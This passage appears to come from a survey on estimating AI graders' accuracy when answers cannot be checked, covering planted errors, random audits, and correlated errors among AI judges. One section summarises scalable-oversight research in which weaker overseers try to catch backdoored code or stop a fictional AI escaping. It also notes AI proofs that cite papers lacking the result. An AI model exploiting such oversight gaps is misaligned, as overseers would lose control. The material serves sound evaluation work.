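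In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned these referee reports into a test for AI graders. They dropped one system whose proofs contained many errors and kept only proofs that every referee called flawless or every referee sent back for major revisions, which left 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. Requiring the referees to agree makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes borderline proofs, which graders probably find hardest too. Three correct proofs are far too few to measure sensitivity, since a grader that accepts only 37% of correct proofs would still accept all three about one time in twenty.

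Barkallah and colleagues built a larger set from mathematics papers whose authors had posted a correction. They searched the revision notes for mentions of a faulty lemma or theorem and found 100 papers with 109 known errors. These are natural mistakes in proofs their authors had believed. With eight attempts at each proof, GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the errors in AI-written competition proofs but only about 60% of those in the papers.

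Even 60% may be too high for research papers in general. The key contains only errors that someone noticed and admitted, and unnoticed errors may be harder to find. Graders also got credit for naming the right lemma, even if they objected to it for the wrong reason. False alarms are even harder to count, because a grader that flags a step that isn't in the key may have found a real error.

### Planting errors in correct answers

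Testers can also put a mistake in a correct answer, so they know where the flaw is and can choose what kind it is. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, did this for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each proof they picked a target mark from 0 to 7, then inserted errors that should lower the mark to that target under a marking scheme. They made 48 solutions by hand. Two annotators gave the same mark to 58% of them and marks within one point of each other to 85%.

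The group also had an AI model plant errors in solutions, criticise the results and revise them until the errors matched the target mark. In an audit of 50 of these solutions, the experts' marks matched the intended ones exactly in 67% of cases and came within one point in 83%. The intended mark was off by more than a point in the remaining 17%, which can happen when a planted error is more or less serious than intended.

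It matters even more whether graders catch planted errors as often as natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compared the two for an AI model that answers questions by querying a database. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind, and tested whether an automatic score would hold the answers back. It held back 70% to 90% of the answers with errors that an AI judge had to detect, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself. It would have held back some of the altered answers anyway, since it also held back at least a third of the unaltered ones.

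This difference would badly mislead a user. Suppose 20% of the answers are correct and a grader accepts 90% of those. Its precision would be 53% if its specificity were 80%, but 29% if its specificity were 43.7%.

Planted errors can be hard to catch. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, tested whether AI judges notice conceptual errors that don't affect the final answer. It found almost no natural examples, so it planted 60, each misstating a rule or formula without changing a digit. The four judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors. Planting only wrong digits would not have revealed this weakness.

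Planted errors can look natural but differ in kind from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators took 84% of AI-written faulty programs for students' work and rated the AI-written programs as more plausible than the real ones. But about two-thirds of the AI-written programs had a faulty condition or an error at the edge of a range, while more than a quarter of the real ones didn't fit any of the study's categories. A grader that is good at finding faulty conditions would score higher on the AI-written programs than on the real ones.

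The First Proof referees often found that AI systems wrote out the routine steps of a proof in great detail but rushed through the hardest step, sometimes by citing a paper that didn't contain the result. Testers can imitate this flaw by replacing the argument for the hardest step with a confidently worded citation. Altering a digit in a routine calculation wouldn't test whether graders catch this kind of flaw.

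People also need to read artificial items. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI models inserted contradictions into research papers, and human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit the surrounding sentences. A grader could spot some of these without understanding the paper. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a length limit cut off one model's texts and created a false effect. Larger samples, a replication, a plausible explanation and a controlled experiment all made the effect look more convincing. The researchers found the fault only when they read the texts.

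Testers can plant errors only in answers they know are correct, so this method is limited to solved problems. But they could take a machine-checked proof of a formerly open conjecture, write it out in ordinary mathematical prose, alter one step, and see whether graders notice. They would need to check that the altered step fails, since the changed argument may still be valid.

### Keys that arrive late

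Some answers that nobody can check today will be checkable in a year or two, when the correct answers are known. Testers can record a grader's verdicts now and score them then. The grader can't have trained on correct answers that nobody knew yet. *OEIS Open* (2026) also points out this advantage of open problems.

Forecasts are the simplest case, because many have a date when the outcome will be known. But a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an analyst gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable, so testers need many forecasts to tell whether a grader can recognise good ones.

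Replications of experiments are also an imperfect answer key. Suppose half of a set of reported effects are real, and a replication succeeds for 80% of the real effects and 5% of the false ones. A grader that judged every effect correctly would seem to be wrong 12.5% of the time when scored against the replications.

Machine-checked proofs give a much more reliable answer key. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" that the proof has a certificate from Lean. Anyone who had recorded a grader's verdicts on earlier attempts could now mark some of those verdicts right or wrong.

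If a conjecture is later proved, only some of the earlier attempts can be marked, because the proof shows that every claimed disproof was wrong but not whether any other claimed proof was valid. A disproof would settle more, since it would show that all the claimed proofs were wrong. Confirming that a proof is correct usually requires someone to formalise that particular proof. Answer keys that become available later therefore tend to cover many wrong answers and few correct ones, which makes it easier to measure how often graders reject wrong answers (specificity) than how often they accept correct ones (sensitivity).

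The formal statement may also miss the point of the original question. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a vaguely worded problem. Lean could confirm the proof, but people had to decide whether the formal statement was what Erdős had meant. Even a small checking program can be unreliable. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that another benchmark of open problems dropped two problems in July 2026 because the programs for checking them might not recognise a correct solution.

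The main weakness of relying on answer keys that become available later is that some answers get resolved much sooner than others. Suppose a grader judges 400 fairly hard answers with 90% accuracy and 600 very hard ones with 60% accuracy. A year later, half of the fairly hard answers have a key but only 5% of the very hard ones do. The grader's accuracy on those 230 answers is 86%, compared with 72% on all 1,000.

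Testers can correct this by giving each resolved answer a weight of 1 divided by its group's chance of being resolved:

estimated accuracy = sum of weights of correct verdicts / sum of all weights

The resolved answers include 180 correct verdicts with a weight of 2 and 18 with a weight of 20, for a weighted total of 720 correct out of 1,000, or 72%. This works if testers know which group each answer belongs to and if, within each group, answers that the grader judged correctly are no more likely to be resolved than those it misjudged. Weighting can't make up for missing very hard answers if none of them are resolved.

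In AI mathematics, testers often don't know how likely a problem is to be resolved. *OEIS Open* notes that reports of AI systems solving open problems generally don't disclose which problems the systems tried. The solved problems also come disproportionately from a few sources. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 AI results on open problems, 14 of them linked to Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that such records mix machine-checked proofs, expert reviews and researchers' own reports, which support different conclusions.

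It helps to test on a fixed list of items. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project that ran an AI system on all 353 Erdős problems that had a formal statement at the time. The system resolved nine, so we know that it tried the other 344 without resolving them. Testers could likewise choose the answers for a grader in advance, record every verdict, and report how many answers remain unresolved.

### Random expert audits

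If experts can mark the answers but not all of them, testers can choose a random sample. Ameur and colleagues recommend this over reusing error rates from other items, because the testers control the selection themselves. Their method starts with a guess, for each answer, of the chance that it is correct. The guess can use the grader's verdict and anything else the testers know. Experts then mark some of the answers, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

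estimated share correct = average over all answers of [guess + (expert's mark − guess) / chance of audit]

The second term is zero for answers that the experts didn't mark. If an answer had a 10% chance of being marked and the experts do mark it, it counts ten times, since it stands in for nine others. On average, the second term cancels any error in the guesses, so bad guesses make the result less precise but don't bias it.

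If 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6 accepts 460 answers. From experience with easier answers, the testers guess that 70% of the accepted answers and 3% of the rejected ones are correct, so they estimate that 34% of all the answers are correct. They then audit a random 10%. In a typical sample, experts mark 46 accepted answers and find 14 correct, and mark 54 rejected ones and find 6 correct. Under the testers' guesses, those counts would have been about 32 and 2. The correction is (14 − 32.2 + 6 − 1.6) × 10 / 1,000, or about −14 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 20%.

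The audit also gives the grader's error rates. Of the 20 correct answers in the sample, the grader had accepted 14, so its estimated sensitivity is 70%. With only 20 correct answers, that estimate could easily be off by 20 points.

Ameur and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with four AI agents. Corrections that used error rates from other data were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Random audits kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent. The group also worked out how to direct audits towards the answers with the most uncertain guesses. This helped only slightly in their example, where plain random audits gave a variance about 8% above the lowest possible.

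Testers shouldn't keep checking the results and stop as soon as they look clear. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every answer, the intervals contained the true value at every check in only 54% of simulated runs. Intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5% of runs, but were wider.

If the reviewers in the UQ study had picked 91 of the 144 questions at random and settled each one, their 11% estimate of precision would have been accurate to within about 4 points. Because they didn't, precision could be anywhere from 7% to 44%. But a random audit requires a verdict on every selected answer, including those that experts would rather skip.

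### When the experts are wrong

Experts make mistakes too. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with a background in olympiad mathematics marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, then they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

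0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives an error rate of about 5%. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If the judges had made only this kind of mistake, each would have accepted about 8% of the flawed proofs and rejected none of the correct ones.

The calculation can't detect mistakes that both judges make. If another 5% of the proofs contained a gap so subtle that every judge missed it, the agreement rate would still be 90.4%, but about 10% of the marks would be wrong. Judges could also decline to mark a proof that was too complex or outside their expertise, so the corpus leaves out some of the proofs that are hardest to judge.

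Errors in the key limit what testers can learn about a good grader. If the errors are independent of the grader's,

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − key error) + (1 − true accuracy) × key error

If 5% of the human marks are wrong, a perfect grader would agree with 95% of them. GPT-5, using a majority vote over five attempts, agreed with the human marks on 90.8% of the test proofs. This implies a true accuracy of about 95%, which would be about as accurate as a human judge. But if GPT-5 overlooks the same gaps in proofs as the judges, its true accuracy is lower.

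Giving graders the official solution doesn't seem to fix this problem. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave it to eight AI graders, the graders' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and GPT-5's hardly changed. For research proofs, a second or third referee is probably a better use of money.

### Weaker graders as stand-ins

Testers can use weaker graders instead of looking for harder items. In a design that AI safety researchers call sandwiching, non-experts judge an AI model's answers, sometimes with help from AI, and experts check their judgments. For example, first-year students could judge answers to doctoral-level chemistry questions, and chemists could then mark the students' verdicts. Testers hope that experts will judge answers beyond their own level much as the students judge these.

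Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success in such tasks depends on the gap in ability. They set a weaker AI overseer against a stronger AI opponent in four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right without seeing the text they are arguing about. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for malicious code, and in Wargames, it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping. The chance that the overseer wins follows the Elo formula from chess:

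chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

This is the Rasch model in different units, where one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points. Each AI model has separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues fitted these ratings to the model's general rating from a public website where people compare chatbots. They expected a straight line with a flat stretch at each end, because a very weak player can't play at all and a perfect player can't improve.

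They used the fitted lines to estimate how well oversight would work through a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step does. For a total gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picks sides at random is right in half of single debates.

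These estimates assume that the lines continue without levelling off. Suppose an overseer and an opponent start with equal ratings, and the opponent's rating rises by one point for every point it gains in general ability. At a general ability gap of 400, the overseer would win 9% of the time. If the opponent's rating stopped rising after 200 points, the overseer would win 24% of the time. Results from gaps below 200 can't show which will happen.

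Sandwiching also relies on a stronger assumption, that a given gap in general ability has the same effect at every level. The fitted lines suggest that it doesn't. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than opponents did, so the same gap became less harmful at higher levels. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more, so it became more harmful. For example, suppose each point of general rating adds 1 point to an overseer's rating in the game and 1.5 points to an opponent's, and the two are level at a general rating of zero. An overseer with a general rating of zero would then win 15% of games against an opponent at 200, while an overseer at 400 would win only 5% against an opponent at 600.

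Testers also need to know why the overseer loses. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their malicious code worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker opponents, and only the detection rate would matter for a grader of proofs.

Error rates measured below the expert level can therefore support a prediction about error rates above it, but only if the relationship between the error rate and the gap from grader to answer has held across several levels. Testers could have school pupils judge undergraduate answers, undergraduates judge doctoral answers, and doctoral students judge research answers. If equal gaps led to similar error rates each time, it would be reasonable to expect the same one step higher. The prediction could still miss errors that experts can't see, because experts can write an answer key that reveals the students'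 blind spots, but nobody can yet list the experts' own.

### Judging a solution by its usefulness

A correct solution to a hard problem should help with related problems. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, used this idea to score solutions without a key to the problem itself. They show an AI model the hard problem and one proposed solution, then ask it to solve a closely related question with a known answer. They repeat this many times:

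usefulness = share of attempts at related questions that succeed after the model has seen the solution

In one example, the hard problem asks for a quantity associated with one algebraic structure, and a related question asks for the same quantity for a different structure. A solution that uses the right method should help with both. One of the wrong solutions confuses two ways of counting, which would lead to a wrong answer to the related question too.

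The group tested the method on 192 research-level problems, including variants of the original 70. Each original problem had nine AI-written solutions, four correct and five wrong. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, the most useful solution was correct for 76% of the problems. The same model as an ordinary judge gave its highest score to a correct solution 67% of the time. Picking one of the nine at random would yield a correct solution 44% of the time.

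The usefulness method had the greatest advantage on the hardest problems, where testers need it most. As problems became harder for the model to solve, its scores as a judge separated correct from wrong solutions much less clearly, while the usefulness scores still separated them well. Two of the four judges gave above-average scores to more than half of the wrong solutions, compared with only 8% to 14% under the usefulness method. Many of the solutions that the judge scored too highly were polished but left out essential steps, so they gave the model little help with the next problem.

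On easier competition problems, the ordinary judge chose a correct solution 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the method using related questions. The method fails when the solver can already answer the related questions, because a good solution can't help it much, and when the solver can't answer them even with a good solution. Testers therefore need related questions of intermediate difficulty whose answers they know. Son and colleagues paid experts about $600 for each problem with its related questions and solutions. They also got promising results with questions written by AI models, but AI models supplied the answer key for that test.

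A solution with the right method and a slip in the last line is useful even though it is wrong, while a valid proof that relies on a trick specific to one problem may not help with any other. On the research problems, combining the usefulness score with the judge's score sometimes worked better than using either alone. For Qwen3-235B, a simple classifier classified 67% of the solutions correctly with the judge's score, 73% with the usefulness score and 80% with both.

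Son and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on open problems. It could work there if mathematicians have already solved some special cases, which could serve as the related questions. To convert a usefulness score into a probability that a solution is correct, testers would need solutions to similar problems that are already known to be right or wrong. They would also have to assume that a given score implies the same chance of being correct for an open problem as for a solved one.

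## Estimating accuracy from agreement among graders

The methods so far all need some answers already known to be right or wrong. Testers can estimate accuracy without such answers if several graders judge the same answers and make their mistakes independently. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method for this in 1979, to estimate how often doctors were wrong when several had assessed the same patients.

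### Making a key out of verdicts

Dawid and Skene's method starts with a rough answer key and improves it in rounds:

1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a provisional key.
2. Use that key to estimate the base rate and each grader's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities as the new key, and stop when the numbers settle.

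In step 3, the odds that an answer is correct start at base rate / (1 − base rate). Each grader that accepts the answer multiplies them by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and each grader that rejects it multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Suppose 30% of the answers are correct, and sensitivity and specificity are both 80% for the first grader, 75% for the second and 70% for the third. An answer then has a 92% chance of being correct if all three graders accept it, and a 20% chance if only the first does.

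Statisticians call this a latent class model, because every answer belongs to one of two classes, correct or wrong, that nobody observes directly.

### Working backwards from three graders

With three graders, testers can calculate the error rates directly. They score each verdict as 1 for accept and 0 for reject, then subtract the grader's average score to get a deviation. The covariance of two graders is the average product of their deviations, and the third central moment is the average product of all three deviations.

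Let J be a grader's Youden's index (sensitivity + specificity − 1). On correct answers, the grader's verdicts are on average (1 − base rate) × J above its overall mean, and on wrong answers they are base rate × J below it. If the graders err independently, averaging the products gives the formulas that Ameur and colleagues use:

covariance of graders 1 and 2 = V × J1 × J2

third moment = V × (1 − 2 × base rate) × J1 × J2 × J3

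where V = base rate × (1 − base rate). The three graders in the example have indices of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and V is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Their covariances are therefore 0.063 (graders 1 and 2), 0.0504 (1 and 3) and 0.042 (2 and 3), and the third moment is 0.01008.

Testers who have only the verdicts see these four numbers and must work backwards. They can first combine them so that the graders' indices cancel out:

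third moment² / (product of the three covariances) = 1 / V − 4

The left side is 0.762, so V is 1 / 4.762 = 0.21, and the base rate is either 30% or 70%. The index of grader 1 is then

J1 = √(covariance 1,2 × covariance 1,3 / (V × covariance 2,3)) = √(0.063 × 0.0504 / (0.21 × 0.042)) = 0.6

The same calculation gives 0.5 and 0.4 for the other two. To separate the two error rates, testers use the share of answers that each grader accepts, which is 38% for grader 1:

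specificity = 1 − accepted share + base rate × J = 1 − 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.80

Its sensitivity is 0.6 + 1 − 0.80, which is also 0.80.

Choosing between 30% and 70% requires an assumption, because a batch with 70% correct answers would produce the same verdicts if all three graders were worse than chance, with indices of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4. Testers assume that graders accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, so they choose 30%.

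Two graders judging one batch of answers aren't enough, because they provide three numbers (the share of answers each accepts and the covariance of their verdicts) for five unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two graders can be enough if they judge two batches with different base rates and each grader's error rates are the same on both, but testers can't expect equal error rates if one batch is harder. Three graders provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which leaves none to check whether the graders err independently.

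### When graders fall for the same answers

Suppose that 30 of every 100 answers are correct, 60 are wrong in ordinary ways, and 10 are wrong but so plausible that the three graders accept them as often as they accept correct ones. The verdicts then look exactly like those from a batch with 40 correct answers. The formulas give a base rate of 40% and a specificity of 80% for the best grader, but the true figures are 30% and 71%. They also imply that an answer all three accept is correct 95% of the time, but the true figure is 71%.

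Adding more graders that fall for the same 10 answers wouldn't improve the estimate. The model would still fit perfectly, because it divides the answers into the two groups that best explain the verdicts, and these may not be the correct and incorrect answers. A severity model fails similarly when all its graders are too lenient.

Real AI graders do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The key was the most common label among 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the nine:

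effective number = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the effective number of judges was 2.2. At that correlation, adding judges could never raise the effective number above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such pair. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. If the models had the same error rates but independent errors, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the actual majority vote, at 70.7%.

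Some of the 51 pairs may not be real errors. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had picked the key's label. But on RewardBench, where the key is more clear-cut, the effective number was also only 2.0.

Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or architecture, but also between models that are individually more accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern on 400 RewardBench pairs:

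| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The mixed panel provided the most independent evidence but was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models from different companies, so a high effective number doesn't guarantee that a panel's verdicts are right.

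The effective number can even rise as the verdicts get worse. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered part of the answer key so that a group of judges with the same bias was often wrong together. As they altered more of the key, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But the decisions with the strongest support were right 90% of the time when a twentieth of the key was altered, and only 79% of the time when a fifth was.

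### Whether shared errors grow with difficulty

Graders will be wrong together more often on harder items even if their correlation stays the same, simply because each of them makes more mistakes. For two graders with the same error rate,

chance that both are wrong = error rate² + correlation × error rate × (1 − error rate)

If two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.4, both graders are wrong 4.6% of the time when each is wrong 10% of the time, and 25.6% of the time when each is wrong 40% of the time. Kohli's results fit this pattern. Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and five from the third on which they disagreed least.

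There is much less evidence about whether the correlation itself grows. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models had an effective number of 2.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.39 on all the pairs. The difference is modest, and mixing easy and hard items raises the correlation on its own, because all the graders do well on the easy items and badly on the hard ones.

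Variation in difficulty also doesn't seem to explain most of the shared errors. Kohli found that adjusting for human disagreement accounted for 7% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, or 14% when the items were divided more finely. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the items were for open-weight models, the correlation between frontier models hardly changed on RewardBench (from 0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on a set of safety questions.

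However, both studies may have adjusted for the wrong kind of difficulty. The items that people disagree on aren't always the ones that are hard for AI models. On RewardBench, the errors of frontier and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, so the open-weight models' mistakes are a poor guide to which items are hard for a frontier model.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with another kind of automated judge. It listed several possible causes, including overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions and similar training, but couldn't separate their effects. Without knowing the cause, testers have no good way to predict how much error graders will share on items the answer key doesn't cover.

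### Asking the same grader many times

Testers can easily collect repeated verdicts from one grader on any answer. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested whether ten verdicts from one model can be treated like verdicts from ten graders. They used seven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times under each of three prompts.

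The models mostly repeated their own verdicts. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. A latent class model that assumes independence treats this consistency as evidence of accuracy, so ten acceptances of the same wrong answer count as strong evidence that the answer is correct. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the latent class model underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) every time, with a median shortfall of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the true value.

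Zhang and Martinez's alternative, the beta-binomial model, gives each answer its own chance of acceptance. These chances vary around the grader's sensitivity for correct answers and around its false acceptance rate for wrong ones. One extra parameter, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, sets how widely the chances vary. The model needs at least five verdicts per answer to estimate this correlation. On the balanced set, 90% of its intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value, but these intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average.

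The statistical model also assumes that graders have a positive Youden's index, which can be false on hard items. In the hardest condition, the researchers used harder questions and withheld the reference answers, so the graders had to solve each problem themselves. This condition is the most like grading an open problem. All seven graders had an index of zero or below, meaning they accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones, so the statistical model can't recover their error rates. Frontier graders might do better, since these were fairly small models and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could.

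Testers can find out whether the index is positive only by checking some answers. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the correct verdicts for 10% of the items in the hardest condition, the average error in the estimated base rate fell from 27 percentage points to 4. They chose those items so that the share of correct answers matched the whole set, which makes the improvement look larger than it would have with randomly chosen items. The revealed verdicts hardly helped identify which of the other answers were correct.

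Repeated verdicts also get harder to use as they become more consistent. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.9 between verdicts, the beta-binomial model underestimated the error rate by 19 percentage points, almost as much as the independence model did.

### Fixing the graders' biases with a few keyed batches

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used answer keys for some AI models' work to estimate the quality of other models' work. Fourteen AI models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then judged one another's comments. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid comments, so no vote among them could have caught these.

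Voting rules made the estimates of each author's share of valid comments somewhat more accurate. Rejecting any comment that at least four judges rejected gave estimates that were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a simple majority. The researchers needed human marks to find that four was the best threshold.

They then tried a regression that estimates each author's share of valid comments and each judge's two error rates. With 14 authors and 14 judges, it has 196 accepted shares to estimate 42 unknowns, but different sets of values can fit those shares equally well. Suppose a judge accepts 93.9% of one author's comments and 91.8% of another's. If the judge accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, the authors' true shares are 90% and 80%. If it accepts 96% of valid comments and 85.5% of invalid ones, they are 80% and 60%. The same stretch and shift of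 the authors' true shares can fit all the judges' accepted shares at once, with each judge's error rates adjusted to match.

A keyed batch settles this by showing how often each judge is wrong. With no keyed batches, the regression's largest error averaged 15.8 points. With one keyed batch, the regression did about as well as the best voting rule, and with five its error was 1.2 points. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because five of the six authors with human marks had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments. Predicting each author's share as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points.

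Jain and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every author, and note that these rates might vary with the difficulty of the problem. For answers that nobody can check, the keyed batches would have to come from easier answers, and error rates measured on those might not transport to the harder ones.

### Allowing for a limited amount of dependence

Medical statisticians have long dealt with diagnostic tests that err on the same patients. In 2001 Dendukuri and Joseph modelled these shared errors with a hidden trait of each patient that affects several tests at once, but their method relied on prior information. Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that estimated error rates can depend heavily on how researchers model the dependence between tests. People testing AI graders would need items with known answers to choose between such models.

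Ameur and colleagues instead set a limit on how far shared errors can move the covariances and the third moment, and report every base rate consistent with that limit. In the three-grader example, suppose shared errors raise each covariance by 0.02 and leave the third moment unchanged. The formulas then give a base rate of 37% instead of 30%, and indices of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.47. Testers who knew that shared errors could account for up to 0.02 of each covariance would report a range that includes 30%.

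In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the true success rate was 52.5% and the independence formulas gave 50.2%. The right limit gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. A limit half as large gave 45.7% to 54.7%, which looked more precise and still happened to contain the true rate. You can't tell from the same three judges' verdicts which limit is right. The researchers recommend taking the limit from human-marked items, tests with deliberately altered items, or a range chosen in advance.

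None of these methods is entirely satisfactory for answers without a key. Human marks on easier items may understate the dependence between graders' errors, altered items may not fool graders the way natural errors do, and a range chosen in advance is only a guess. If experts can mark some of the answers, Ameur and colleagues prefer random audits, which don't need a model of shared errors.

### Reporting a range for any kind of dependence

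Chen and colleagues make no assumption about how graders' errors depend on one another. The base rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%, whether there is one grader or many, unless testers know minimum values for sensitivity and specificity. If they do, they calculate a range for the base rate from each grader and keep the part where all the ranges overlap.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three AI models that judged whether each of 1,000 chatbot responses was toxic. Experts had labelled 65% of the responses toxic.

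| Information used | Possible share of toxic responses |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 0–100% |
| Claude-2's verdicts and error rates | 16–79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and error rates | 39–73% |
| GPT-4's verdicts and error rates | 50–71% |
| All three models, keeping track of which model gave each verdict | 50–71% |
| All three models, with only the number of votes for each response | 35–73% |

Adding the two weaker models to GPT-4 didn't narrow the range, and recording only the number of votes nearly doubled its width. When the researchers allowed for sampling error in the measured error rates, the range for all three models widened to 47–74%.

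Testers can also use unanimous verdicts to estimate the minimum share of answers that are correct. If at least 90% of the answers that every grader accepts are correct, and every grader accepts the same 20% of the batch, then at least 18% of the batch is correct. But testers need keyed items to justify the 90%. The error rates in the table came from the experts' labels for the same responses, which testers wouldn't have for answers that nobody can check.

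The ranges do allow one check without an answer key. If one grader's assumed error rates imply that 10% to 30% of the answers are correct, and another's imply 40% to 60%, at least one set of assumptions is wrong. Error rates measured on easy items might fail this check on harder ones. Rates that pass could still be wrong, because graders that all get worse in the same way may keep giving overlapping ranges.

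### Reference graders that share the errors

Testers often compare AI graders with a reference, such as scores from human experts, that sets the standard for quality. This works if the experts' mistakes are unrelated to those of the AI graders, but people and AI models may well accept the same polished but wrong argument.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, proposes a way to measure this overlap. The model treats an AI judge's score as the sum of three parts: the quality of the answer, an error that all the judges share, and the judge's own error. A reference score also reflects quality and has its own error, but may contain more or less of the judges' shared error. With at least two judges and two references, testers can calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from quality:

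variance of quality = (K × P − M1 × M2) / (K + P − M1 − M2)

Suppose the covariance between two judges is K = 1.8, the covariance between two references is P = 1.125, and each judge's covariance is M1 = 1.2 with the first reference and M2 = 1.5 with the second. The variance of quality is then (KP − M1M2) / (K + P − M1 − M2) = 0.225 / 0.225 = 1, and the other 0.8 of the covariance between the judges comes from shared error. Someone who had only the judges' scores would attribute all 1.8 to quality. M1 and M2 are both greater than the variance of quality, so both references contain some of the shared error.

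Sunkavalli's formula doesn't require testers to assume that either reference is clean, and making that assumption about the wrong one can lead to a wrong estimate. In one simulation, the second reference's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the judges' shared error. A standard method that assumed the first reference was clean estimated this correctly when the assumption was true. When the first reference's correlation was 0.6, the standard method put the second reference's correlation at about zero, which made it look clean, while Sunkavalli's formula still gave 0.5.

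So far the formula has worked only in simulations. It assumes that quality affects every judge's scores equally, and that the shared error does too, so every pair of judges should have the same covariance. Sunkavalli tested this assumption on two real panels before using the formula, and both failed. The covariances varied more than twice as much as the test allowed for three people who had rated 431 stories, and almost three times as much for six AI models from different providers that had judged 499 answers to mathematics and science questions.

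Sunkavalli also applied the formula to the AI panel despite the failed test, using artificial references with known correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The formula's estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible because a correlation can't be greater than 1. Adjusting for how strongly each judge responded to quality brought the estimates much closer to the true values, but this required the answer key.

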